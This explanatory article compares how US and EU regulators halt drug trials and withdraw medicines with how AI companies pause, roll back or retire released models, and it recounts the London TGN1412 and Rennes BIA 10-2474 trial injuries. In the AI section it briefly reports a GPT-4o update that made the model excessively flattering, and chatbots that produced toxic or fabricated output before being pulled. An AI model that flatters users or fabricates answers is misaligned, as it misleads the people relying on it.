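# Stopping drug trials and withdrawing released AI models: clinical holds, terminations, pauses and rollbacks compared

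## What it means to stop a trial or pull a model

A clinical trial tests a drug in people to learn whether it is safe and whether it works. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a halt to a trial, and the company behind the trial can also end it. A drug can also be taken off the market after doctors have begun to prescribe it. Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) models have also withdrawn or restricted them after release, in one case within 16 hours. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to two of its newest models.

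Stopping a drug trial or withdrawing an AI model prevents further doses or conversations. Its effect on earlier ones is much less obvious and depends on the product. The body may clear a pill in days, but an altered gene can stay for life, and a company can't recall a model file that thousands of strangers have copied. The main point of comparison is therefore what stopping can undo once harm has appeared, and what remains.

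### The path of a drug

Before anyone gives a new drug to people, its sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND) with the FDA. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) define the sponsor as whoever takes responsibility for a trial and initiates it. The sponsor is often a drug company, but it can be a university, a public agency or a single doctor. Investigators give the drug to participants. An IND contains the results of animal tests, details of manufacture, any earlier data from humans and the study plan, called the protocol. The FDA has 30 days to review it. If the agency imposes no hold in that time, the IND takes effect and the trial may begin.

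Testing in people usually runs through three phases, and FDA's *Step 3*, a plain-language guide to clinical research, gives their typical sizes. In phase 1, which lasts several months, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body can tolerate. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It supplies most of the safety data, because rare or slow side effects can go unnoticed in the smaller, shorter studies.

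According to the same guide, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that start phase 1 get through phase 3. Sponsors usually drop the rest without being ordered to, because the results are disappointing or the money runs out. The FDA describes clinical holds as rare.

Until the FDA approves the drug, the sponsor may not market it or advertise it as safe or effective. After phase 3, the sponsor can file a marketing application. After approval, doctors can prescribe the drug generally, and the FDA and the company watch for harm in patients who were not selected for a study.

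### Holds, terminations and market withdrawals

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to the sponsor to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it has, investigators may not start new people on the drug, and the FDA expects them to take current patients off it unless the agency specifically permits treatment to continue for the patients' safety. That exception matters because stopping a drug suddenly can also do harm. The grounds for a hold range from poor paperwork to an unreasonable and significant risk of injury.

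Holds also differ in breadth. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for staff at the agency's drug centre, distinguishes a full hold, which stops every trial under an IND, from a partial hold, which stops only some trials or part of one. A partial hold might block new enrolment or higher doses while existing patients continue. Under either kind, the blocked work can resume only after the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may. To have a hold lifted, the sponsor sends a complete response, which must address every deficiency in the hold letter, and the FDA then has 30 days to reply. The agency may still decide that the response resolves none of the deficiencies.

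Unlike a hold, a termination ends the IND. Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, the sponsor must then close every trial under the IND and recall or dispose of the unused drug. The FDA generally tries informal talks or a hold first, then proposes termination and gives the sponsor 30 days to answer. If a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to health, the agency can skip these steps and terminate the IND immediately. Even then, the rules expressly allow it to reinstate the IND if new submissions remove the danger. Sponsors can also end an IND themselves by withdrawing it at any time.

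ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry of trials, defines a "suspended" study as one that has stopped but may start again, and a "terminated" study as one that has stopped and will not restart. A "withdrawn" study is one that stopped before enrolling its first participant, so the term does not refer to taking a drug off the market. The University of North Carolina reprints the registry's definitions in a glossary.

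A market withdrawal removes an approved drug from sale. Under eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA can withdraw its approval on evidence that the drug is unsafe or does not work, after offering the manufacturer a hearing. It can also ask the manufacturer to waive the hearing and take the drug off the market voluntarily. If the public faces an imminent hazard, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval before an expedited hearing.

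The FDA's recall rules use "market withdrawal" more narrowly than everyday speech does. eCFR's *General Provisions* limits the term to removals or corrections that involve a minor violation or none at all, such as routine stock rotation. It defines a "recall" as a firm's removal or correction of a product against which the FDA would take legal action. The broader, everyday sense of "market withdrawal" is the useful one for a comparison with AI.

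### The path of a model

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most of the best-known models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests over the internet. The makers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download. This difference largely determines what a stop can achieve. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release. The plan covers only models whose access somebody still controls, and the paper judges that the same restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on open models.

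The provider of a hosted model updates it while people are using it, replacing the weights but keeping the product's name. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), counted five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within a year of launch. For each update, the company trains the model further, first on examples of good answers and then on ratings of the answers it produces. Staff then run standard tests and safety checks, and experts try the model by hand. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. If the results look good, the company releases the update to all users, a step that took two days in April 2025.

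Providers can also change a model's behavior more quickly by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that they place before each conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the April 2025 update went wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version of the model.

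### Pauses, rollbacks, suspension orders and retirements

"Pullback" means any removal or restriction of a released model or one of its features. Complete shutdown is the most extreme form. O'Brien and colleagues list milder measures, including blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs and forbidding high-stakes uses.

A pause is a pullback that the company intends to be temporary. In a rollback, the company replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, so users keep a working service throughout. A suspension order comes from a government and forces the company to cut off access. The leading example is the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Bloomberg Law, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called it unprecedented and reported that it came in a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying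 Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order after 18 days, and access returned the next day.

Retirement is the planned, permanent end of access to an older model, usually to save the cost of running it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company usually first marks a model as deprecated, recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company intends retirement to be permanent but could restore a retired model, because it has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

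Five pullbacks supply most of the evidence on the AI side:

- **Tay**, a Microsoft chatbot, produced toxic messages, and by the count of O'Brien and colleagues the company pulled it within 16 hours in 2016.
- **Galactica**, a model from Meta for scientific text, lasted three days in 2022 before the company took it down over fabricated answers.
- **Gemini**, Google's AI assistant, lost the ability to make pictures of people when Google paused that feature in February 2024.
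- **GPT-4o** became so flattering after the April 2025 update that OpenAI rolled it back.
- **Claude Fable 5**, from Anthropic, was one of the two models in the June 2026 suspension order.

### Which stop resembles which

The ways of stopping a drug trial correspond only roughly to the ways of stopping an AI model, and the differences are often the most useful part of the comparison.

| AI stop | Nearest drug stop | Where the likeness fails |
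|---|---|---|
| Limit on some users or features | Partial hold | The company normally decides, with no regulator involved |
| Pause | Clinical hold | The company can restart whenever it likes, and the product is already in general use |
| Rollback | No close match | A drug maker cannot replace a medicine in every patient within a day |
| Suspension order | Emergency suspension of a drug's approval | Drug rules provide for an expedited hearing; the 2026 AI order rested on export controls |
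| Retirement | Withdrawal of approval at the maker's request, for a drug no longer on sale | Access to a hosted model ends at once, while leftover pills stay in cupboards |
| Permanent removal because of harm | Market withdrawal | The maker can release a successor without a new approval |

The order suspending Fable 5 is closer to the emergency power over approved drugs than to a clinical hold, because the model was already on general release when the order arrived. It is easy to mistake for a clinical hold because a government issued it, it took effect at once and the same government could lift it.

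### Enrolled patients and the general public

Clinical holds and most AI pullbacks happen at different stages, and this difference affects nearly the whole comparison. A clinical hold comes before approval and affects a small number of people whom investigators have enrolled one by one. Most AI pullbacks affect a product the public is already using, so they have more in common with market withdrawals, even when the company calls them pauses.

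Withdrawing a released model can affect far more people than stopping a drug trial. A phase 1 trial usually has 20 to 80 participants. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", three days after its launch. Even 100 million people would be more than 30,000 times the number in a large phase 3 trial.

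Drug trials and released AI models differ in more than scale. Trial investigators know who took which dose on which day, and they examine those people on a schedule, often alongside a control group that did not get the drug. An AI provider may have records of conversations, but it sees little of what users did afterwards. Trial participants have also agreed to take part in an experiment, while most users of a released chatbot probably think of it as a finished product.

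Drugs and AI models also differ in their legal starting point. The FDA can keep a proposed trial from starting because information about its risks is missing. To withdraw a drug already on the market, the agency needs evidence against it and must offer a hearing. None of the five AI models needed a government licence before release, so there was no approval to suspend. The decision fell to the company or, for Fable 5, to officials using a power designed for exports.

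People also come to rely on products in general use. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before other businesses had built much on them, and worried that companies would hesitate to pull a model that many services depended on. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they withdraw an approved medicine, but much less so when they stop a phase 1 trial.

AI's closer counterparts to a clinical hold come earlier, when a company calls off an A/B test or decides against a launch, and outsiders seldom hear of them. Withdrawing a restricted release is also close to a clinical hold. Mythos 5, the second model in the June 2026 order, shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On the same evening, a single letter shut down something like a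 trial in Mythos 5 and something like a mass-market product in Fable 5. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

How much harm any of these stops can prevent depends heavily on latency, the time between exposure and when the harm can be detected. Drug testing copes with long latency by keeping the early groups small, so if a side effect takes a year to appear, only dozens or hundreds of people have taken the drug by then. General release removes that limit, so a company that pulls a popular model after three days, which is very fast by the standards of medicine, may still have exposed far more people than a four-year trial would have.

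## How the FDA halts a trial

Most of the procedure for a clinical hold is in 21 CFR 312.42, a section of the federal regulations that the FDA issued in 1987 and last amended in 2009. Two branches of the agency apply it. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug center) reviews most conventional medicines, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (the biologics center) reviews vaccines, blood products and cell and gene therapies.

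### What prompts a hold

The FDA imposes many holds during its 30-day review of a new investigational new drug application (IND). According to the FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an older handbook entry, the drug center uses a hold when it does not believe, or cannot confirm, that a study can go ahead without unreasonable risk. Reviewers therefore don't have to show that a drug is dangerous. Once a trial is running, a safety report, a new protocol or a change to an existing one can raise the same doubt.

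An inspection can also lead to a hold. The FDA wanted this option, according to its *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004), because disqualifying an investigator generally takes many months or years, and the investigator may go on treating participants until the process ends. A hold takes effect at once, and the FDA can confine it to the investigator's own site. Grounds include hiding life-threatening side effects, falsifying safety data and enrolling people whose other conditions put them at extra risk. The FDA may act on preliminary evidence if it is credible, but poor record-keeping alone would seldom justify a hold at that stage.

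### From first doubt to order

The FDA must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), a manual for the biologics center's staff, describes the process for a new IND. Reviewers who see a possible ground for a hold meet with their branch chief and then, if resources allow, send the sponsor questions by day 21 of the 30-day review. They study the answers and, at least two business days before the deadline, send a recommendation to the director of the clinical division, who makes the decision. Since January 2026, the manual has no longer required staff to notify senior leadership of a hold. If staff try but fail to reach the sponsor, the center may impose the hold without discussion.

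The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone, email or fax. For a trial already under way, staff normally telephone the sponsor to name the studies that must stop and briefly give the reasons. If they have to use email or fax instead, they may schedule a call afterwards to clarify the reasons, but the sponsor may not use that call to dispute them.

The FDA must explain a hold in writing as soon as possible, and within 30 days at most. A sponsor may therefore have to stop a trial immediately and then wait up to a month for the letter it must answer.

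Companies asked for more protection when the FDA was drafting these rules. One commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of other holds. Another wanted holds unrelated to participants' safety or rights to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused both requests in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the 1987 notice that answered the comments. It argued that it had to be able to stop trials quickly because reviewers had only 30 days before a new trial could begin, and sponsors could then change the trial significantly without advance notice.

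Sponsors therefore appeal a hold after it takes effect. Under the current rules in the eCFR, they first take the dispute to the officials who reviewed the IND. They can suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, but the trial stays stopped in the meantime. At least one company, the gene therapy developer Regenxbio, has gone to court. It sued in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, saying that the FDA had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold in January 2020, according to *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

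### Grounds for a hold, by phase

For a phase 1 trial, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) gives five grounds:

- Participants face, or would face, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training or experience to run the study.
- The investigator brochure, which tells investigators what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
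- The IND contains too little information to assess the risks.
- A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. Several exceptions apply.

All five grounds for a hold apply in phases 2 and 3 too. In those phases, the FDA can also impose a hold if the study plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

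Some commenters on this extra ground said the FDA should not stop a trial over its scientific quality at any phase. Another wanted the ground to cover phase 1 too, arguing that nobody can judge a study's safety without examining its science. The FDA answered that a later-phase trial with a hopeless design exposes people to risk and produces nothing of scientific or regulatory value. It chose the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself, so that reviewers would not stop trials over trivial or easily corrected faults. In phase 1 it preferred to leave design to sponsors and encourage innovation. It accepted that a few poor studies might go ahead as a result, but thought this unlikely and not a significant danger, because reviewers would still check safety.

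In practice, design and safety are hard to separate. The FDA's current examples of reasons for a hold include a trial that doses all participants at the same time with a product likely to cause an unpredictable acute reaction. This is a design fault that could injure every participant at once. Other examples concern the product itself, such as impurities that might be hazardous or a drug that can't stay chemically stable for the length of the trial. In others, animal data do not support the planned dose.

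The rules add grounds for stopping studies that are not "adequate and well-controlled", meaning rigorous enough to test whether a drug works. The FDA may stop such a study if the study draws participants away from a rigorous trial, if there is too little of the drug for both studies, or if patients could have a drug with a better balance of benefit and risk. In these cases the agency normally intends to block only new enrollment and let current patients continue, whereas an ordinary hold usually takes them off the drug too.

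### Partial holds, inactive status and termination

A partial hold lets the FDA stop only the part of the research that has the problem. In 1987 a commenter asked whether the agency would halt a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. The FDA replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part, and it changed the rule so that the first message to the sponsor must identify the studies affected.

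Even a partial hold can threaten a drug's approval. In September 2026 the FDA placed a partial hold on opakalim, an epilepsy drug, a few weeks after Biohaven sold the rights to it. Alvarado (2026) reports in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug* that the hold affected a study that some analysts thought necessary for approval.

If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status. It must give the sponsor 30 days to object, and a continuing dispute over the hold may be a good reason to keep the IND active. Once an IND is inactive, investigators must return or dispose of the drug. To start again, the sponsor submits new plans and waits up to 30 days, much as with a new IND. If the IND stays inactive for five years, the FDA may propose terminating it.

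Terminating an IND requires a more senior official and more steps than ordering a hold. A division director can order a hold, but only the director of the drug or biologics center can terminate an IND at once when the danger is immediate. In other cases, under eCFR's *Termination* (2026), the sponsor loses the IND if it does not answer the FDA's proposal to terminate within 30 days. If the sponsor answers and the FDA is unconvinced, the sponsor has ten days to request a hearing. After an immediate termination, the hearing concerns whether to reinstate the IND.

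The grounds for termination include misconduct by the sponsor, such as making false statements, failing to report serious side effects or selling the drug without justification. In phases 2 and 3, the FDA may also propose termination if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work. The FDA has said that a sponsor whose IND is terminated can propose new studies under another IND.

### The sponsor's own duty to stop

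Under eCFR's *Review of ongoing investigations* (2026), a sponsor must act without waiting for the FDA if it determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk. The sponsor must stop the trials that present the risk as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after deciding that they should stop. It must also notify the FDA, the ethics boards that oversee the trials and every investigator who has ever taken part, account for the remaining stock of the drug, and send the FDA a full report.

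A weakness of the deadline is that it runs from the sponsor's decision, and the rule doesn't limit how long the sponsor can take to reach that decision after the first sign of harm.

After a sponsor stops a trial for safety reasons, the FDA's biologics center may impose a clinical hold without first trying to resolve the matter with the sponsor. Dosing has already stopped, so participants may notice no difference, but the sponsor can no longer restart the trial on its own.

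### The European Union's corrective measures

Under Article 77 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, each country where a trial is running can revoke the trial's authorization, suspend the trial or require the sponsor to change any aspect of it. The country needs justified grounds for considering that the trial no longer meets the regulation's requirements. Unless it must act immediately, it first asks the sponsor or the investigator for an opinion, which they must give within seven days. The FDA also talks to the sponsor first, but its rules set no time limit. The European measure applies only in the country that takes it, so a trial could stop in one country and continue in its neighbor. The country that acts must immediately inform the others concerned through the EU's shared portal.

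### How often, why and for how long

Clinical holds appear to be fairly common for new INDs, judging by the FDA's figures, although the agency has described them as rare. In fiscal year 2013 its drug center received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them, about one in eleven, on hold within 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical problems and then animal toxicology. The rate was similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers. More than half of the INDs on hold became active within a year.

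The biologics center had much higher hold rates until recently. *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported the center's figures for fiscal 2021 to 2024. Counts of holds come from Pink Sheet, which obtained the center's numbers through a freedom-of-information request.

| Period | Center and measure | Result |
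|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | Drug center, share of new INDs put on hold | 8.9% |
| Fiscal 2021 | Biologics center, share of INDs put on hold | 26% |
| Fiscal 2022 | Same | 22% |
| Fiscal 2023 | Same | 13% |
| Fiscal 2024, to the third quarter | Same | 8.4% |
| Fiscal 2018 | Drug center, all holds | 234 |
| Fiscal 2022 | Same | 380 (259 full, 121 partial) |
| 2018 | Biologics center, cell and gene therapy holds | 147 |
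| 2022 | Same | 70 |
| 2023, part of the year | Same | 40 |

The counts include holds on trials already running, so they can't be converted into a rate for new INDs. Holds on cell and gene therapies fell by half, while holds at the drug center reached a 12-year high.

The biologics center's hold rate was already high in fiscal 1997, when its INDs were almost twice as likely to go on hold as the drug center's, according to Pink Sheet's *CBER Twice As Likely To Use Clinical Hold Than CDER*. The center's products partly explain the difference. *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes common weaknesses in cell therapy applications, including incomplete donor screening, inadequate contamination checks and animal studies that do not support the human dose. The commentary draws largely on regulators' guidelines and does not count how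 often each problem leads to a hold.

Most evidence on how long individual holds last comes from company disclosures. Among the cases that Pink Sheet listed, the FDA lifted a hold on a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy after two months and one on a gene therapy for Pompe disease after about seven months. A partial hold on a sickle cell treatment lasted a year. These cases are not a representative sample and are skewed toward holds that ended.

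### Whether holds come too readily or too late

Complaints that the FDA imposes holds too readily peaked in 2023. Two members of Congress, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Peter Marks, the head of the agency's biologics center (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2023). They said the center seemed to be stopping some cell and gene therapy trials over issues that a conversation might have resolved, and warned it not to use holds to gain more time for review. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency's questions could start arriving on day 29, and that some trials never came off hold after several rounds of them.

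Some of the numbers in this dispute are unreliable. The letter repeated estimates that the biologics center issued 90% of all FDA holds and that cell and gene therapies accounted for 40%. It cited Endpoints News' *Hold the phone, biopharma* (2022), which reported on an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies. Clinical Leader (2024) compared the same 40% with the 2% of registered trials that involve such therapies. Pink Sheet's counts for 2022 give the biologics center about 23% of the two centers' holds, and cell and gene therapies about 14%. An outside analyst would mostly see holds that companies had announced, which may explain the gap.

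Other figures in the letter give the critics some support. From 2014 to 2021, requests to run trials rose by 43% and holds by 66%, so holds per request rose by about 16%. Marks blamed inexperienced sponsors and INDs that lacked key information, but he also said his center's workload was a factor. If reviewers put trials on hold because they are short of time, that is close to what the two members of Congress were complaining about.

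The later fall in the biologics center's rate, from 26% to 8.4%, is better evidence. Christopher Joneckis, an official at the center, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and staff training. If he is right, many of the earlier holds were avoidable. But a more lenient standard could also have produced the fall, and the published rates don't show which explanation is right. In *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, all current or former FDA officials, studied their own agency's 2023–2024 pilot program. The program reduced gene therapy holds, according to Inside Health Policy.

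The FDA is still trying to reduce the number of clinical holds. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), it proposed pairing sponsors with experienced research institutions that would help them prepare phase 1 applications and submit them in stages. One stated goal was to minimize the need for holds. The agency formally announced the pilot in September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

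A hold can be reasonable even when it rests on a single case. In January 2026 the FDA stopped trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies after a preliminary analysis of one brain tumor in one participant, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*. One case is weak evidence that a treatment causes cancer, but waiting for a second would have meant giving more people a treatment that doctors can't reverse.

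The opposite complaint, that holds come too late, is harder to test because hold statistics leave out every dangerous trial that the FDA allowed to proceed. The main evidence for it is how the system works. A new trial can begin after 30 days even if no one at the agency has declared it safe, and the FDA then relies heavily on sponsors and investigators to report harm. In its guidance on misconduct, the FDA acknowledged that its usual enforcement could be too slow to protect participants. A hold can protect them sooner, but only after someone has told the agency about the problem or an inspector has found it.

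## Two first-in-human trials that went wrong

A first-in-human trial gives people a drug that researchers have tested only in animals and the laboratory. Two such trials in Europe injured healthy volunteers so badly that investigators changed how they give first doses. In London in 2006, six men became critically ill within hours of a single dose. In Rennes in 2016, one man died and others suffered brain damage after five or six daily doses. Both trials stopped only after the volunteers had taken the doses that harmed them.

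### TGN1412, London, March 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that attached to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which direct much of the immune response. It could activate T cells without the signal they normally need from their main receptor. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. In animals, antibodies of this type had mostly increased the number of T cells that restrain the immune system, with no sign of harm.

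Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the intensive care doctors who later treated the volunteers, described the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). On March 13, eight healthy men came to a unit that the research company Parexel ran in the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the antibody, at 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and two received salt water. The infusions began at 8 a.m. and were started 10 minutes apart, so the eighth man's began about 70 minutes after the first man's. None of the treated men had a headache, the first common symptom, until at least 50 minutes after his own infusion, so most of the group had already received their doses before anyone could have reported one.

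Within an hour of infusion, the typical level of one cytokine in the men's blood, a protein that immune cells use to signal inflammation, had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per milliliter. By the fourth hour it was above 4,600. The men had back pain, nausea and diarrhea, and some shook violently. About four hours after infusion their blood pressure fell, and soon afterwards their temperatures approached 40°C. At five hours one man was struggling to get enough oxygen. The unit's doctors gave the first steroids, to calm the immune reaction, about half an hour later.

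Staff took blood samples at eight hours and, as the protocol required, sent them to a laboratory elsewhere, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse. The samples showed that the typical count of lymphocytes, the white cells that include T cells, had fallen by 97%.

At 12 hours one man needed a ventilator and went into intensive care. Doctors moved the other five there at 16 hours, fearing they would deteriorate in the same way. All six had damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting, and needed a form of dialysis. Four improved markedly after two days. The other two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16, and the sicker man developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

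All six survived, and within 30 days their T-cell counts were close to their starting levels. But the Royal Statistical Society (2007) referred to long-term consequences in some cases, and *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody design, describes permanent injury to some volunteers.

The UK medicines regulator suspended the trial, as The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reported. The suspension protected anyone who would have received TGN1412 later, but it could not help the six men, who had each received their only dose before the first symptom appeared and now depended on intensive care. Their cytokine levels fell after the first steroid doses, but without an untreated group nobody can say how much the steroids helped.

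### Why the animal data misled

To choose a first dose, researchers commonly start with the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest dose at which animals show no harm. They convert it to a human equivalent and give people a small fraction of that. TeGenero used this kind of calculation to set its starting dose, and *TGN1412*, a review of the case, calls the calculation "dangerously wrong".

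The method works only if the drug does much the same thing in the animal as in a person, and TGN1412 did not. The reaction in the volunteers came from a type of experienced T cell that carries CD28, the antibody's target, in people but not in the monkeys used for testing. According to the review *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew about this difference in 2006. The monkeys' tolerance of high doses was therefore no evidence that the drug was safe for people, and dividing their dose by a safety factor gave no real margin of safety.

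Regulators tested the batch the men had received and found no contamination or manufacturing error. An expert group appointed by the UK government and led by Gordon Duff concluded that the antibody had harmed the men by acting on its intended target. The group warned that any drug that acts mainly on human molecules carries the same hazard, because it will have weaker effects in other animals. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* summarizes the findings.

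The review of the case says that the developers should have been more cautious after slight cytokine release in the monkeys, and that they did too few tests on human cells. But Suntharalingam and colleagues wrote that the animal studies had shown no cytokine release of this type. In a 2007 laboratory study, *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, researchers reproduced the reaction in human white blood cells by fixing the antibody in place before exposing the cells to it. A test on human cells could therefore have given a warning, but the researchers described this procedure as new.

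### BIA 10-2474, Rennes, January 2016

The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474, a pill, mainly as a painkiller. It blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Other companies had developed about ten drugs that blocked the same enzyme. Several had stopped development because the drugs worked poorly, but none had reported brain damage.

Bial hired a French company, Biotrial, to run the trial. *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by an independent committee that the French medicines agency, ANSM, convened, reconstructs what happened. Between July and October 2015, 48 volunteers took single doses that rose in eight steps from 0.25 to 100 mg. In the next part, six volunteers in each group of eight took the drug once a day for ten days, and the other two took a placebo. The daily dose was 2.5 mg in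 the first group, then rose to 5, 10 and 20 mg in later groups. By the end of the year, 84 people had taken the drug in the trial without serious harm.

The 50 mg group began on January 6, 2016, and everyone in it took each dose at the same time. On the evening of January 10, after his fifth dose, one man went into the hospital in serious condition. At 8 a.m. the next day, the other five volunteers on the drug took their sixth dose while the hospital was still waiting for the results of tests, including a brain scan. Biotrial later said that the man's first symptoms had been mild and that it had expected him back that day.

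The trial stopped on January 11. Biotrial said it stopped at 10 a.m., when the company learned that the man had probably had a stroke. French government inspectors said it stopped in the afternoon, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai clinique trois manquements majeurs*. Both times were too late to prevent the sixth dose.

The other five volunteers entered the hospital over the following days. The committee gives the dates as January 11 to 13 in its description of their symptoms, but as January 13 to 15 in its description of the trial. The man who had fallen ill first was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began, and he died on January 17. Two others grew worse for three or four days before stabilizing, and left the hospital with lasting memory and coordination problems. Two had mild symptoms and recovered, and the sixth had none. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor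 of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*, by the hospital's doctors Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, reported damage in part of the brainstem and in the hippocampus, which is essential for memory.

The committee thought BIA 10-2474 had probably built up in the brain and attached to something other than its target. The drug was much less selective than its competitors. At higher doses the body also seemed to clear it more slowly, so each daily dose added to what was left of the last. That would explain why 50 mg a day caused brain damage when a single dose of 100 mg had not.

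### What an earlier stop would have changed

Stopping the dosing on January 11 spared each of the five remaining volunteers four more doses, which would have raised their total from 300 to 500 mg. It also kept another group from taking the planned 100 mg a day. But it could not remove the drug already in the volunteers' bodies, and two of them continued to deteriorate afterwards.

Stopping the evening before would have spared the other five volunteers their sixth dose. That might have reduced the harm, though it is hard to say by how much. It probably could not have prevented all of it, because by then all six had taken 250 mg, the amount that had made the first man ill. He died, while the five who took 300 mg survived, so the sixth dose did not by itself determine who was worst affected. But the drug's concentration in the blood was still rising slightly with the fifth and sixth doses. If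 the damage began only above some threshold, as the committee suspected, the sixth dose could have pushed one or more of the volunteers past it.

Giving the sixth dose was also wrong because the other volunteers could not give informed consent to continue. The inspectors found that Biotrial had not told them about the man in the hospital. They also criticized Biotrial for failing to gather the information it needed to decide whether to continue, and for waiting until January 14 to inform the medicines agency.

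The best opportunity to stop had come before anyone took 50 mg. From animal data, Bial could expect the drug to block FAAH completely at a dose between 10 and 40 mg, but in the volunteers 5 mg blocked it almost completely. Larger doses could therefore have little further effect on FAAH, but they could affect other parts of the body. The committee thought that Bial and Biotrial should have revised their plan once they knew this. Instead, they raised the daily dose from 20 to 50 mg, a steeper increase than any before it.

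Biotrial also began dosing the 50 mg group when the most recent blood measurements available were from the 10 mg group. Measurements from the 20 mg group later showed exposure starting to rise faster than the dose. If Biotrial had waited for them, it might have found a reason to stop before anyone was hurt.

### Dosing one person first

Duff's group recommended that in higher-risk trials, investigators give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear before treating anyone else (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). This practice is called sentinel dosing. In London, all six treated men reacted severely within about 90 minutes, so dosing any one of them first and waiting a few hours would have spared the other five.

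Sentinel dosing would have worked less well in Rennes. The investigators used a form of it for single doses, giving the drug to one volunteer and placebo to another before treating the other six in the group. They did not use it for repeated doses, where the harm appeared only on the fifth day. The committee later recommended staggering those doses as well. If one volunteer had been a day ahead of the rest and had fallen ill on the fifth evening, the others would have taken 200 mg by then instead of 250. But only three of the six had severe symptoms, so a single sentinel would have had about an even chance of giving a clear warning.

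### Starting doses and stopping rules

In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials, which *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes as a direct result of the London case. For higher-risk drugs, developers could be expected to start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person. Researchers estimate this level by working out how much of the drug produces a detectable response, using evidence such as tests on human cells. The older method is based on how much of the drug an animal can take before it is harmed. The two methods can lead to very different starting doses for a drug like TGN1412, which can provoke a violent reaction in people but almost none in monkeys.

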